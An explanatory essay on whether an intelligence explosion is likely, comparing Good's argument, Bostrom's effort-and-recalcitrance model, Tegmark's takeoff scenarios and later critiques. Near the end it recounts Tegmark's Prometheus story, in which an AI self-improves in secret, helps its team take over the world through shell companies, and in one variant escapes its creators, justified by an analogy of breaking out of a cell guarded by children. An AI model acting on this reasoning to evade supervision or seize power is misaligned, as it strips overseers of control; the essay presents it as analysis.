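# Is an Intelligence Explosion Likely, or One Possibility Among Several?

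## What an intelligence explosion is, and what is being asked

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence that comes from AI systems improving AI. If a machine can do the work of the people who build machines, it can help to build a better one. That machine would do the work better still, and progress might then far outpace anything human researchers could manage. The idea dates from the 1960s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the physicist Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) brought it to a wide public. It has since moved into policy. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) urges governments to prepare for one. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

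How likely an intelligence explosion is depends a good deal on what the term covers, and people who use it disagree about its meaning.

### Good's argument

The argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good put it in a few sentences, which break down like this:

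1. Suppose that people build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine is also a better designer, so the process repeats.
5. The result is an intelligence explosion, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

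The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that step 4 is only implicit in Good. Good thought the conclusion followed "unquestionably", and added that people would never need to invent anything again, so long as the machine told them how to control it.

The steps make it plausible that each machine can design a better one, but they don't establish how much better it will be or how long the design will take, and the conclusion depends on both. If the first redesign makes a machine 10% more capable, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on, every machine designs a better successor, as Good requires, but none is ever 22% better than the original. If every redesign instead doubles capability but takes twice as long as the one before, capability rises in a straight line, without accelerating. An explosion requires gains to stay large and redesign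 times to stay short for long enough to matter. Whether AI research behaves that way is an empirical question that can't be answered from Good's premises.

Good also assumed more than necessary, because a machine only has to beat people at designing AI, not at everything, to start the loop. Tegmark puts the tipping point there, using an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who pictured human skills as a landscape and the abilities of computers as a rising sea. Once the water reaches AI design, machines can take over the work of improving machines from people, and the rest of the land may go under quickly. Chan and colleagues think that AI research may well be automated before most other work, because it happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success. So the feedback could begin while AI is still worse than people at many other things.

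### The vocabulary

Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement. An AI system helps build a better one, which helps build a better one still. Ord uses the term very broadly, to include both a system that edits its own files and one that builds a new system from scratch. It applies even if people still do nearly all of the work, and even if the gains taper off. In this sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun in a small way. Ord's examples include an AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in AI computing. An intelligence explosion is only one possible outcome of recursive self-improvement.

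Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, can do nearly all intellectual tasks about as well as people. Tegmark's definition is a little stricter, requiring AI to do any cognitive task at least as well as humans. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence.

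Bostrom sorts takeoffs by how long they last. A fast one takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on the subject, observes that the speed affects which responses are feasible. A takeoff lasting hours, for example, would leave no time to pass a law. Tegmark also includes the possibility of no takeoff at all. All of these cases are measured from the arrival of human-level AI, so a forecast of that date is not a forecast of takeoff speed. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 may agree about what happens next.

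The speed depends partly on compute, the computing power developers use to train and run AI systems and to carry out experiments. AI can advance through more and better chips or through better software, meaning algorithms, data and code. Building the factories for better chips typically takes years, while better software can be used in the next round of research almost immediately. Chan and colleagues therefore focus on what they call a software-driven intelligence explosion, which software improvements alone are enough to produce while the stock of chips stays roughly constant.

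### Three meanings of "explosion"

Tegmark uses the term in two ways within one book. A glossary in the first chapter defines an intelligence explosion as recursive self-improvement that rapidly leads to superintelligence. In the fourth chapter, Tegmark calls any process an explosion if its power grows at a rate proportional to its current power. Such a process grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, as a population or the number of neutrons in a nuclear bomb can. This second definition doesn't require speed, so a quantity that doubles once a century qualifies. Tegmark speaks of a fast takeoff when the doubling time is hours or days.

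Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion includes speed. They mean a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, breaking with the rapid but largely steady progress of the last few years. They admit that there is still no precise test for such a break. The research group Forethought, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, considers any cut-off "ultimately fairly arbitrary".

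A third meaning comes from mathematical models of growth. In some of these models, capability grows without limit as a particular date approaches. Ord recounts a simple example, published by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985, in which AI takes over the research that doubles the speed of computers. Each doubling makes the AI work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the second takes one year and the third half a year, and by the end of the fourth year the speed is infinite. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. The usual view is that the model stops being accurate before that date.

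The table compares the three. The first column of figures keeps the doubling time constant at 4.5 months, which is Chan and colleagues' estimate of how long software progress alone takes to double the efficiency of AI training. The second follows their calculation of what might happen once AI does all AI research, with each doubling taking about 76% as long as the last. The third is Solomonoff's example.

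| Months needed for | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 24% shorter | Each doubling 50% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 4.5 | 4.5 | 24 |
| 2nd doubling | 4.5 | 3.4 | 12 |
| 3rd doubling | 4.5 | 2.6 | 6 |
| 9th doubling | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| First nine doublings together | 40.5 | 17 | 47.9 |
| An endless series of doublings | never complete | about 19 | 48 |

Growth like that in the first column is an explosion in Tegmark's exponential sense, but for Chan and colleagues it is today's pace. The second column becomes an explosion in their sense after about a year and a half, when progress is ten times as fast as now and a year's worth at the present rate takes about five weeks. This assumes that returns to research hold up and that neither compute nor data runs short, which are large assumptions. Extended further, the same formula also reaches infinity less than two months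 later. Chan and colleagues do not believe that would happen, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

A curve can be explosive in the strictest mathematical sense and still grow slowly for most of its course. Solomonoff's series reaches infinity in finite time, yet it trails steady doubling for more than three years. By month 40, the steady process has nearly finished its ninth doubling, while Solomonoff's has completed two. Only the shapes of the curves are comparable, because the first two columns track training efficiency and the last tracks computer speed.

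Popular accounts tend to treat these concepts as one. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), an explainer for the Future of Life Institute, uses "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "fast takeoff" as names for the moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. But in Bostrom's scheme, machines could surpass people and then take a century to become superintelligent.

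People can therefore disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is likely only because they mean different things by the phrase. Someone who takes it to mean infinite growth may reject the idea because nothing physical grows without limit, while someone who takes it to mean years of progress fitting into months may think one is close. Both can be right, and Chan and colleagues hold both views. They take the possibility of such rapid progress seriously and also expect progress to eventually hit computational and physical limits.

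A takeoff can also be slow even when AI compresses progress. Suppose that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would take 300 years at today's pace, but AI makes progress ten times faster, so each year brings a decade's worth of advances. The transition would then take 30 years, which is a slow takeoff by Bostrom's measure.

Whether an intelligence explosion is likely depends on what exactly is supposed to grow. Tegmark rejects any single number for intelligence, since abilities differ from one goal to another. One system is clearly more intelligent than another only if it does at least as well on every goal and better on at least one, so "twice as intelligent" has no settled meaning. Recent growth models often avoid this problem by tracking efficiency, meaning how much AI labour a given amount of compute can supply. Ord remarks that these are strictly models of a "labour explosion",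 and that the lack of a model of rising intelligence is still an important gap.

### Possible, probable, worth preparing for

Even with a fixed definition, it matters which question someone is answering. Calling an explosion possible can be a very weak claim. Tegmark notes that no law of physics prevents people from building machines more intelligent than themselves, but this doesn't establish how fast progress would be. Chan and colleagues go further and describe a coherent pathway to a software-driven explosion that fits the existing evidence, though neither claim includes an estimate of how likely an explosion is.

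Judging whether an intelligence explosion is likely requires comparing it with the alternatives, and the two best-known books differ in how confident they are. Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff looks likely, though a slow one "cannot be excluded". Tegmark notes that well-known researchers disagree and concludes that nobody knows yet.

Whether an explosion deserves preparation depends on the stakes and the cost of preparing as well as on the odds. Tegmark's comparison is home insurance. People buy it because the chance of a fire is not negligible, without expecting the house to burn down, and Tegmark defends a modest investment in AI safety research in the same way. The reasoning fits in one line. Let *p* be the probability of the event, *L* the harm it would do, *f* the share of that harm a precaution would prevent, and *c* the precaution's cost. The precaution pays, on average, when

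*p* × *f* × *L* > *c*.

If an outcome has a one in ten chance of happening, a measure that would prevent a fifth of its harm is worth up to 2% of that harm. The same reasoning explains why Tegmark spends so long on the most dramatic scenarios without claiming they are the most likely. Unless people can convince themselves that such outcomes are extremely unlikely, they need to understand them well enough to take precautions.

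Unlike buying insurance, some preparations for an intelligence explosion could themselves do damage. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed controls might let a government slow research at every company except one it favours, and they also count delayed benefits as a drawback. A small probability is enough to justify cheap and harmless steps, such as better reporting by AI companies, but the case for expensive or risky ones depends on the size of *p*.

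However, a government that waits until the probability of an intelligence explosion is well known may act too late. Progress during an explosion would outpace ordinary policymaking, so Chan and colleagues want plans ready beforehand. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* likewise predicts that there would be no time for long deliberation or trial and error.

An intelligence explosion can thus be both a serious scenario and one of several. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone gives a fast takeoff 10%, a moderate one 30%, a slow one 35% and no takeoff 25%. The slow takeoff is the most likely single outcome, but a 10% chance of a fast one is still high enough to take seriously. With the same beliefs, the probability this person gives to an intelligence explosion depends on the definition. It is 10% if only fast takeoffs count. If moderate ones count too, it is 40%,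 which is more than the slow takeoff gets. If any exponential growth counts, some or all of the slow cases are included, and the figure could be as high as 75%.

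## Bostrom's argument from effort and difficulty

How long a takeoff lasts depends on how much effort goes into improving the machine and how hard the machine is to improve. In the fourth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) uses these two quantities to argue for a fast or moderate takeoff. The chapter covers only how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, not when human-level AI will arrive.

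The takeoff begins when a machine roughly matches a representative adult in a developed country who can use the information and technology available there. It ends at "strong superintelligence", a level vastly above humanity's combined intellectual capability. Both thresholds are fixed at 2014 levels, so they don't rise when people get better tools.

Bostrom admits that a quick passage from human-level AI to superintelligence can seem fanciful. The Agricultural Revolution took centuries to millennia and the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, so the historical base rate for a change this large within hours or months is zero. The book also puts little weight on charts of accelerating economic growth, so the case for a quick passage has to rest on how the process itself would work.

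### The equation

Bostrom starts from a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In symbols, d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. Optimization power (*O*) is the design effort going into the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance (*R*) is the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its quantities. It is also true by definition, as the researcher Katja Grace notes in *Superintelligence 6*, because recalcitrance just means how little a given effort achieves. The equation yields no predictions without further claims about how effort and recalcitrance will change once AI reaches human level.

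Recalcitrance can rise or fall as work proceeds. People usually make the easiest improvements first, which raises it, but some improvements make later ones easier, which lowers it. Bostrom compares this to a jigsaw puzzle. The corners and edges go quickly and the middle is slow, but the work speeds up again near the end, when few pieces and gaps remain.

An example, which is not Bostrom's and uses illustrative numbers, shows how much depends on this. Suppose a machine does all the work of improving itself, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence, *I*. Let *I* start at 1 and grow at an initial rate of 1 unit a year.

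| As *I* rises, recalcitrance | Growth law | Years until *I* = 10 | Years until *I* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/*I* | d*I*/d*t* = *I*² | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| stays constant | d*I*/d*t* = *I* | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| rises as the square root of *I* | d*I*/d*t* = √*I* | 4.3 | 18 |
| rises in proportion to *I* | d*I*/d*t* = 1 | 9 | 99 |
| rises as the square of *I* | d*I*/d*t* = 1/*I* | 49.5 | about 5,000 |

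The feedback is equally strong in every row, since a machine that is ten times as intelligent always puts in ten times the effort. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, the formula reaches infinity after exactly one year. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to *I*, the added difficulty cancels out the added effort, and intelligence grows linearly. If it rises faster than that, progress slows even though the machine keeps getting better at research.

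The starting rate matters as much as the shape of the curve. If the machine started out gaining 1 unit a day instead of 1 a year, even the straight line would reach 10 in nine days. If 10 counts as superintelligence, that would be a fast takeoff without any acceleration.

### Why effort would rise

Bostrom divides the optimization power applied to improving a system into three parts: the contributions of the system itself, the project building it, and the rest of the world. When the takeoff begins, most of this power still comes from outside the system. But once a machine reaches human level, the method behind it will look very promising, so its developers may work harder, hire more people and buy more computing power, and outsiders may join in. Effort could rise especially steeply if the machine comes as a surprise, because a small project might suddenly become the focus of research everywhere.

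Later the system may reach the crossover, the point after which it contributes more to its own improvement than the project and the rest of the world combined. From then on, each gain in capability proportionally increases the effort going into the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant, capability grows exponentially, and Bostrom thinks the doubling time could be as short as seconds in some scenarios, if the gains come from software rather than from building factories.

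Bostrom gives a numerical example of the crossover's effect. He supposes that people put in a steady effort and the system's capability doubles every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of Moore's law (the long-running rise in computing power per dollar) combined with better software. Because the same effort keeps producing larger gains, recalcitrance must be falling as 1/*I*. At the crossover, the system contributes as much effort as people do, so the total effort has doubled. The next doubling in capability takes 7.5 months instead of 18. By 17.9 months after the crossover, the system is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover, and at 18 months the formula gives infinite capability. Bostrom offers this only as an illustration and expects the pattern to break down near physical limits, if not sooner.

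Much of that speed comes from the assumption of steady effort. Bostrom concedes in an endnote that the chip industry kept adding people and money, so Moore's law overstates what a fixed effort would have achieved. He thinks an 18-month doubling per unit of effort is more plausible once software advances are included. If growing effort explains part of the trend, recalcitrance fell more slowly than 1/*I*, and the curve after the crossover is less steep.

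The choice of scale also matters, because "twice as intelligent" has no settled meaning. A reader in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6* measures a computer both by how many square roots it extracts per second and by how many days ahead it can forecast the weather. If each doubling of speed adds one day to the forecast, then a steady effort can produce exponential growth in square roots per second but only linear growth in forecast days. Recalcitrance for the same machine therefore falls on the first scale and stays constant on the second. An explosion depends on how much better the machine gets at improving AI, and Bostrom's example assumes that a thousandfold gain in capability brings a thousandfold gain in useful effort.

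Grace's main objection is that a project can attract more interest without coming close to a crossover. Effort on particular technologies often increases, but those projects don't come to supply as much of their own inputs as the rest of the world does. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to show how demanding the condition is. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster and its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05% of its work time, so its next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast. Google would approach a crossover only if its products also did things like drive its employees around and organize their thoughts, to the point that making every product 10% better made the staff nearly 10% more productive.

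More money does not guarantee faster progress either. Grace compared public spending on renewable energy, which rose sharply in the early 1980s, with several measures of the technology's progress and found surprisingly little connection. Some of the progress curves were almost straight. This was a quick look at one field, but it shows why we can't assume that progress will accelerate just because investment rises.

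To get from one to the other, Bostrom would need to say roughly how much effort a crossover takes and how far effort is likely to grow, but the chapter gives neither figure. Grace does not call the conclusion false, only insufficiently supported, and on this point the objection is correct. Unlike Google's search engine, software that can do a researcher's whole job contributes to far more than 0.5% of the work. That makes a crossover easier to imagine, but it doesn't show how far from human level the crossover would be.

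The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), an essay by Brian Tomasik, questions whether self-improvement is such a turning point. People already understand the code of today's AI systems, and they are improving machines much less intelligent than themselves, which should be easier than improving something as intelligent as oneself. Tomasik argues that, if anything, AI should be "exploding" before it reaches human level, while it can still copy abilities that people already have. The world economy and the chip industry also use their output to grow further, and neither has taken off at an astounding rate.

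This is a good reason to doubt that progress must leap the moment machines take over, since slow exponential growth can trail fast linear growth for a long time. It is a weaker reason to expect no acceleration afterwards, because software, unlike people, can be copied. Tomasik acknowledges that an AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a person might be worth 10,000 engineers, and that with enough hardware it could also run many copies of itself. Even if the work is as hard for each machine as it is for people, years of research could then fit into very little calendar time. Tomasik considers speed and copying perhaps the strongest arguments for a takeoff that looks rapid to human observers, but he also cites the economist Robin Hanson's view that faster minds might bring a one-time jump in output rather than permanently faster growth.

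### What could make improvement easier

Bostrom thinks it is unsafe to assume that going beyond human level must be harder than reaching it. He describes several ways in which recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system's intelligence, could be low just when a machine reaches human level.

A single missing insight might be holding back the whole field. If everything else is ready when someone finds it, the AI might go from below human level to far above it without pausing in between. Tomasik looks for precedents and finds few. The most groundbreaking advances in machine learning may have halved error rates, which can be commercially important without being an overwhelming jump. Nuclear weapons come closest to a single step that transformed a country's position. A missing insight remains possible, but Grace points out that almost any difficult project could be missing one, so this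 possibility gives no particular reason to expect a leap in AI.

Another possibility is an AI with two parts, one that uses specialized methods and one that reasons generally. As long as the general part gives worse answers, improving it does nothing for overall performance. Once it overtakes the specialized part, the whole system starts to improve at the general part's pace, even though nobody is working any harder. Tomasik doubts this would surprise the developers, because they would closely track each part's performance.

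People may also misjudge progress because they measure minds on a human scale, a point Bostrom takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A village idiot and Einstein seem to us to be at opposite ends of the range of intelligence, but they are close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. An AI could improve steadily for years while still seeming stupid, then pass through the whole human range in about a month.

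Grace observes in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* that neither the two-part system nor the human scale is a case of improvement getting easier. Both explain how people could mistake low recalcitrance for high. A narrower version of Yudkowsky's point still holds, because an AI improving at a steady pace would cross a narrow human range quickly. But passing Einstein is only the start of a takeoff that ends far above humanity's combined abilities, and the width of the human range is little evidence of how quickly the rest would happen.

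A system can improve by learning more, as well as by getting better algorithms, and Bostrom suggests that there might be an overhang of unread material for it to learn from. In his example, an AI reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at the speed of a computer. It thinks much faster than an adult and remembers more but knows much less, so overall it might be about as capable as a person. Within a few weeks it masters the contents of the Library of Congress, which makes it at least weakly superintelligent without any change to its basic design.

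Hardware could also provide an overhang. If the first human-level AI runs on an ordinary personal computer, a million dollars would buy thousands of times as much computing power. Specialized chips might multiply that by another ten or a hundred. Bostrom thinks a stock of ready-made algorithms is less likely, though he suggests neural networks might be an example. They needed too much computing power at first, so researchers set them aside until fast graphics chips made them practical.

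Grace replies that developers would use up such reserves on the way to human level. An AI that reads quickly should already have read most of the internet while it was learning to read. If extra hardware is cheap and useful, its developers should already be using a lot of it. Tomasik makes the same argument about reading. Before an AI could read like a ten-year-old, there would presumably be one that read like a six-year-old, and its owners would have had strong commercial reasons to have it read the internet.

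One answer in the discussion is that understanding might emerge all at once, so weaker systems could not have used the material. But the overhang doesn't explain why understanding would emerge suddenly, so that needs a separate explanation. Grace and Tomasik have turned out to be largely right about content, since developers train language models on much of the public internet long before those models reach human level.

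The evidence on hardware is more mixed. The leading AI systems already need many expensive chips, so nobody could scale one up by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. But training a large model takes far more computing power than running a single copy, so the chips used to train the first human-level AI could immediately run many copies of it. Those chips could also have run many copies of its slightly weaker predecessor, so the change might still be gradual.

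Grace also points out that an overhang is a one-off gain. Once the machine has read the library, it can't read it again for the same benefit. In the equation, an overhang raises intelligence without changing the growth law. It could still set off an explosion if it carried the system past the crossover, so the argument again depends on how far away the crossover is, for which there is no figure.

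### What could make improvement harder

Bostrom finds that recalcitrance, his term for the difficulty of raising intelligence, is already high or will become high on most paths to greater intelligence that do not involve intelligent machines.

| Path | Expected recalcitrance | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Diet and public health | Rising steeply | Most severe deficiencies are gone except in the poorest countries |
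| Education | Probably rising | Fewer talented people now lack good schooling |
| Drugs that improve thinking | May fall, then rise | Neglect may have left some easy gains, but they will run out |
| Genetic selection | Falls, then rises | Testing gets cheaper, but the best existing gene variants run out |
| Brain implants | Very high at first | Connecting a device closely with the brain is difficult |
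| Better organizations | High | Vast effort yields perhaps a couple of percent a year |
| The internet | Moderate, likely to rise | Search engines and email have already taken easy gains |

Some of these paths also have limits on their speed that ingenuity can't remove. Children conceived through genetic selection still need years to grow up, and organizations run by people work at a human pace. Bostrom doesn't see how even a radical improvement in organizations could produce anything faster than a slow takeoff. If superintelligence came by one of these paths instead of through AI, a slow takeoff would be more likely.

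Whole brain emulation means running a detailed software copy of a scanned human brain. Bostrom expects its recalcitrance to plummet after the first success, because the hard part is scanning the brain and interpreting the images. Programmers could then try out changes in software, such as adding neurons to a particular region. But recalcitrance may rise again once they have fixed the most glaring inefficiencies and scanned enough talented people. New laws might also raise it by limiting the copying of emulated minds or giving them a minimum wage, although competition could also lead to looser rules.

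Similar obstacles could slow other kinds of AI. The first human-level system might need expensive supercomputers, and Moore's law may have ended by then. As digital minds use more of the world's chips, the price of running another copy could rise towards the income that copy earns. Bostrom also accepts that nobody knows how hard it would be to improve the software of a human-level AI.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, bases a reply on this kind of difficulty. The model lets both effort and recalcitrance rise in a straight line with intelligence:

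d*I*/d*t* = (*aI* + *b*) / (*cI* + *d*)

Here *aI* is the system's own effort and *b* is outside help, while *c* and *d* set how recalcitrance grows. As *I* becomes large, *b* and *d* matter less, and the growth rate approaches the constant *a*/*c*. Intelligence then grows linearly, as in the fourth row of the example above. Benthall concludes that there would be no intelligence explosion in that case.

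Benthall is wrong to claim that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom's jigsaw comparison covers it, and he argues that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance rises moderately, provided effort grows fast enough. Benthall is still right that self-improvement alone does not produce an explosion, because difficulty can grow as quickly as effort. But linear growth can be fast if *a*/*c* is large. Benthall's model also assumes that recalcitrance keeps pace with intelligence, which needs to be tested against evidence about AI research.

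Benthall tries to show that a machine that only rewrites its own software must run into limits. He focuses on prediction, a skill that most intelligent behaviour requires. An agent can predict better by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from better assumptions or getting better data. Accuracy can't go beyond perfection, and speed can't exceed what the hardware allows. An agent can't improve its starting assumptions just by thinking, because it needs data to learn which ones are wrong, and that data has to come from the outside world.

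The limit may be far above human level, though, leaving a human-level machine a lot of room to improve. Bostrom's chapter also gives a central place to gains from more hardware and knowledge, not just from rewriting software. Benthall acknowledges that the argument is not decisive and that the difficulty of getting hardware and data depends on the machine's surroundings. But an important part of the argument still holds. If progress requires new observations, a faster mind may have to wait for them, which reduces the advantage of its speed.

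### What Bostrom concludes

Early in the chapter, Bostrom says he will give reasons to think a slow takeoff is improbable, and writes that any takeoff "will likely be explosive." His conclusion is more guarded: a fast or moderate takeoff "looks more likely", but a slow one "cannot be excluded". He doesn't say whether fast or moderate is more likely, so his conclusion covers takeoffs lasting anywhere from minutes to years. An objection to superintelligence arriving overnight therefore leaves much of that range unchallenged.

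The conclusion applies only if human-level AI arrives. Bostrom says in the preface that the argument does not depend on a big breakthrough being near, or on anyone being able to predict the date. In 2014 he thought one was "somewhat likely" this century. He adds in an endnote that there might be no takeoff at all, though he thinks something would probably have to prevent it, such as an existential catastrophe. He also warns in the preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong. But like Tegmark, he thinks even a moderately small probability of an explosion would justify taking it seriously.

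In *Superintelligence*, a review article with the same main title as Bostrom's book, the AI developer Goertzel (2015) also expects the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence to last years, not decades, but he objects to how Bostrom reaches that forecast. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had predicted human-level AI in 2029 and a wider technological "singularity" in 2045, and Goertzel expects the interval to be significantly shorter than those 16 years.

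Goertzel complains that Bostrom repeatedly moves from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification. He is mostly criticizing the book's warnings about human extinction, but theculprit reasoning partly appears in the takeoff argument too. Bostrom argues that a missing insight could exist, an overhang might be available, and recalcitrance may be low. At least one of these is more likely to hold than any particular one, but Bostrom gives no probabilities for calculating how much more likely. Goertzel also finds the description of a fast takeoff slanted, because Bostrom describes the game as "lost" before people notice. That objection is fair, but it concerns whether a fast takeoff would be harmful, not how likely one is.

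Grace's reconstruction in *Superintelligence 6* identifies where the argument needs more support. Of its ten steps, three have no page reference to the chapter and do much of the work:

- The ratio of effort to recalcitrance stays high until the crossover.
- A high ratio is enough for explosive growth before then, or else the crossover is close.
- Recalcitrance does not rise much between the crossover and superintelligence.

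Each could be true, but the chapter doesn't establish any of them. Even without them, the argument supports a more modest claim Bostrom makes alongside the numerical illustration, that strong feedback around the crossover tends to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be. None of the objections refutes this claim. But a takeoff can speed up a great deal and still count as slow by Bostrom's measure, so the claim doesn't show that a slow takeoff is unlikely.

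### One project or several

Takeoff speed affects who ends up in control. Bostrom asks whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for it to achieve complete world domination. This depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the time gap between the leader and the next project.

Bostrom uses Cold War technology races to estimate the typical gap between a leading project and its nearest rival. The second country to build a fission bomb did so about 49 months after the first. The gap was about 36 months for a fusion bomb, 4 months for launching a satellite, 1 month for putting a person into space, 4 months for intercontinental missiles and 60 months for missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. A takeoff lasting days would be shorter than any of these gaps, so the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else began.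 In a takeoff lasting decades, several projects would probably advance side by side. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

Projects may end up far apart even if their takeoffs overlap. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If the leader starts six months ahead, it becomes strongly superintelligent at month 12, while its rival doesn't even reach the crossover until month 15. A six-month lead could therefore be decisive even though the takeoffs overlapped for six months. The example depends on progress accelerating sharply after the crossover, so doubts about whether that would happen also apply here.

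Followers can also copy the leader's ideas, hire away its staff or spy on it, and a government might break the leader up. Tomasik adds that any wealthy group close to the frontier, not just one project, could use fast, copyable minds. Capable AI would probably also be in wide use before any system reached full human level, which would help the rest of society respond. This argument is strong if takeoff takes years, but weaker if it takes days, because even a close rival might not have time to catch up.

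A project that gains an advantage might not use it. The United States, for example, was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use its monopoly to take over the world. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI might be less restrained than a human organization, because it might have goals that make a risky bid for total control worthwhile. If the winner suppressed its competitors, it could form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency could be a democracy, a dictatorship or an AI.

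If no project pulls far enough ahead, the outcome is multipolar, with power still divided among many. Bostrom does not consider this outcome safe. In one scenario, based largely on Hanson's work, cheap digital workers can do almost any job, and human wages fall below what people need to survive. Bostrom compares human workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors replaced them. Unlike horses, people can own capital and vote, so they might become extremely rich even without wages if they kept their property. People without property would depend on pensions, charity or redistribution.

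Competition could erode these gains. Bostrom notes that a population of digital minds could double within minutes and soon fill all the available hardware, pushing incomes back towards subsistence. A slow takeoff could also still end with one power in control, since a multipolar world might later unite under a single authority.

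## Tegmark's scenarios and his case for keeping an open mind

Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one. In the fourth chapter of *Life 3.0*, Tegmark uses Bostrom's two quantities, effort and difficulty, but doesn't say which speed is most likely. He spends most of the chapter on scenarios, starting from a short story that opens the book.

### The Omega Team

The story follows the Omega Team, a secretive group inside a technology company, and Prometheus, the AI they have built. Prometheus lags far behind people in many areas, such as social skills. The team has focused on making it extraordinarily good at programming AI systems, because they accept Good's argument and expect a self-improving machine to pick up other useful skills later.

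The team launches Prometheus at 9 a.m. on a Friday. It is slightly worse than they are at programming AI, but so fast that it does thousands of person-years of work within minutes. By 10 a.m. it has redesigned itself once and is slightly better. Version 5.0, at 2 p.m., beats the team's benchmarks by a wide margin. By nightfall they have version 10.0, and they set it to work on small online jobs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They double their money every eight hours until they are making about a million dollars a day. Then they move into animated films, and over a period of years they take over the world.

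The first redesign takes about an hour and the next three average about 80 minutes each. So the redesigns don't get quicker, at least until mid-afternoon. Progress speeds up because the later versions are much bigger improvements than the first.

Tegmark gives the Omegas several advantages, and they do different jobs in the plot:

- **Spare hardware.** The team made up for poor early software with a vast amount of computing power. Prometheus can therefore get much better many times over without anyone building a new chip. With no chips to spare, it might have to wait months or years for more.
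- **Stored data.** The server room has no internet connection, but it holds a copy of much of the web. Prometheus 1.0 can't make use of most of it. Later versions can, and they don't have to wait for anyone to collect it.
- **Secrecy.** The Omegas hide behind thousands of invented worker accounts and a network of shell companies. This doesn't make Prometheus any more intelligent, but it stops governments from seizing the system before the team can use it.
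- **No competitor.** If other companies had similar software, they would drive the price of online tasks down to almost nothing, and the Omegas couldn't keep doubling their money.

In the story, Prometheus can improve so much in one day because of its hardware and data. Secrecy and a monopoly then allow a small team to use that improvement to take control of the world. A reader can find the takeover absurd and still take the one-day improvement seriously.

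Tegmark himself criticizes the plot. He thinks hiding such a large project from state surveillance would already be hard, and that progress in AI may make it harder. In one variation, armed agents, possibly working for a foreign government or a rival, raid the company and take the technology.

### Three steps, none of them shown to be likely

In the fourth chapter, Tegmark divides an AI takeover into three steps:

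1. Build human-level AI.
2. Use it to create superintelligence.
3. Use or unleash the superintelligence to take over the world.

Tegmark sees no guarantee that people will ever take the first step, building human-level AI, but also no watertight argument that they won't, and he no longer thinks a lack of computing power is a strong objection. If they do build it, the second step becomes hard to dismiss, because a human-level AI could design better AI, and the laws of physics seem to allow intelligence far beyond ours. He finds the third step plausible because humans dominate other species by outsmarting them, so something more intelligent might dominate us.

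Tegmark rightly calls these arguments "frustratingly vague and unspecific". An intelligence explosion would be a quick version of step 2, but the argument for step 2 includes no estimate of how long it would take. Three steps can also each be hard to dismiss and still be improbable together. If each one has an even chance of happening once the previous one has happened, the chance of all three is 12.5%. If each has a 90% chance, it is 73%. Both estimates are consistent with what Tegmark says.

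Tegmark turns to detailed stories because he can't take the general argument any further, and he asks readers to take them "with a grain of salt". He starts with the most dramatic ones as a precaution, because nobody can show that they are extremely unlikely. The number of pages he gives to Prometheus therefore doesn't indicate how probable he thinks it is.

Several of the stories are about step 3. In one, Prometheus escapes from the Omegas. Tegmark asks the reader to imagine that a disease has killed everyone else over the age of five, and that a group of kindergartners has locked you in a cell and asked you to help humanity flourish. You would probably try to break out, even though you want the same thing they do, because their supervision slows you down. The analogy gives a reason to worry about controlling a superintelligence once it exists, but no reason to expect one within days.

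### Slower and more crowded futures

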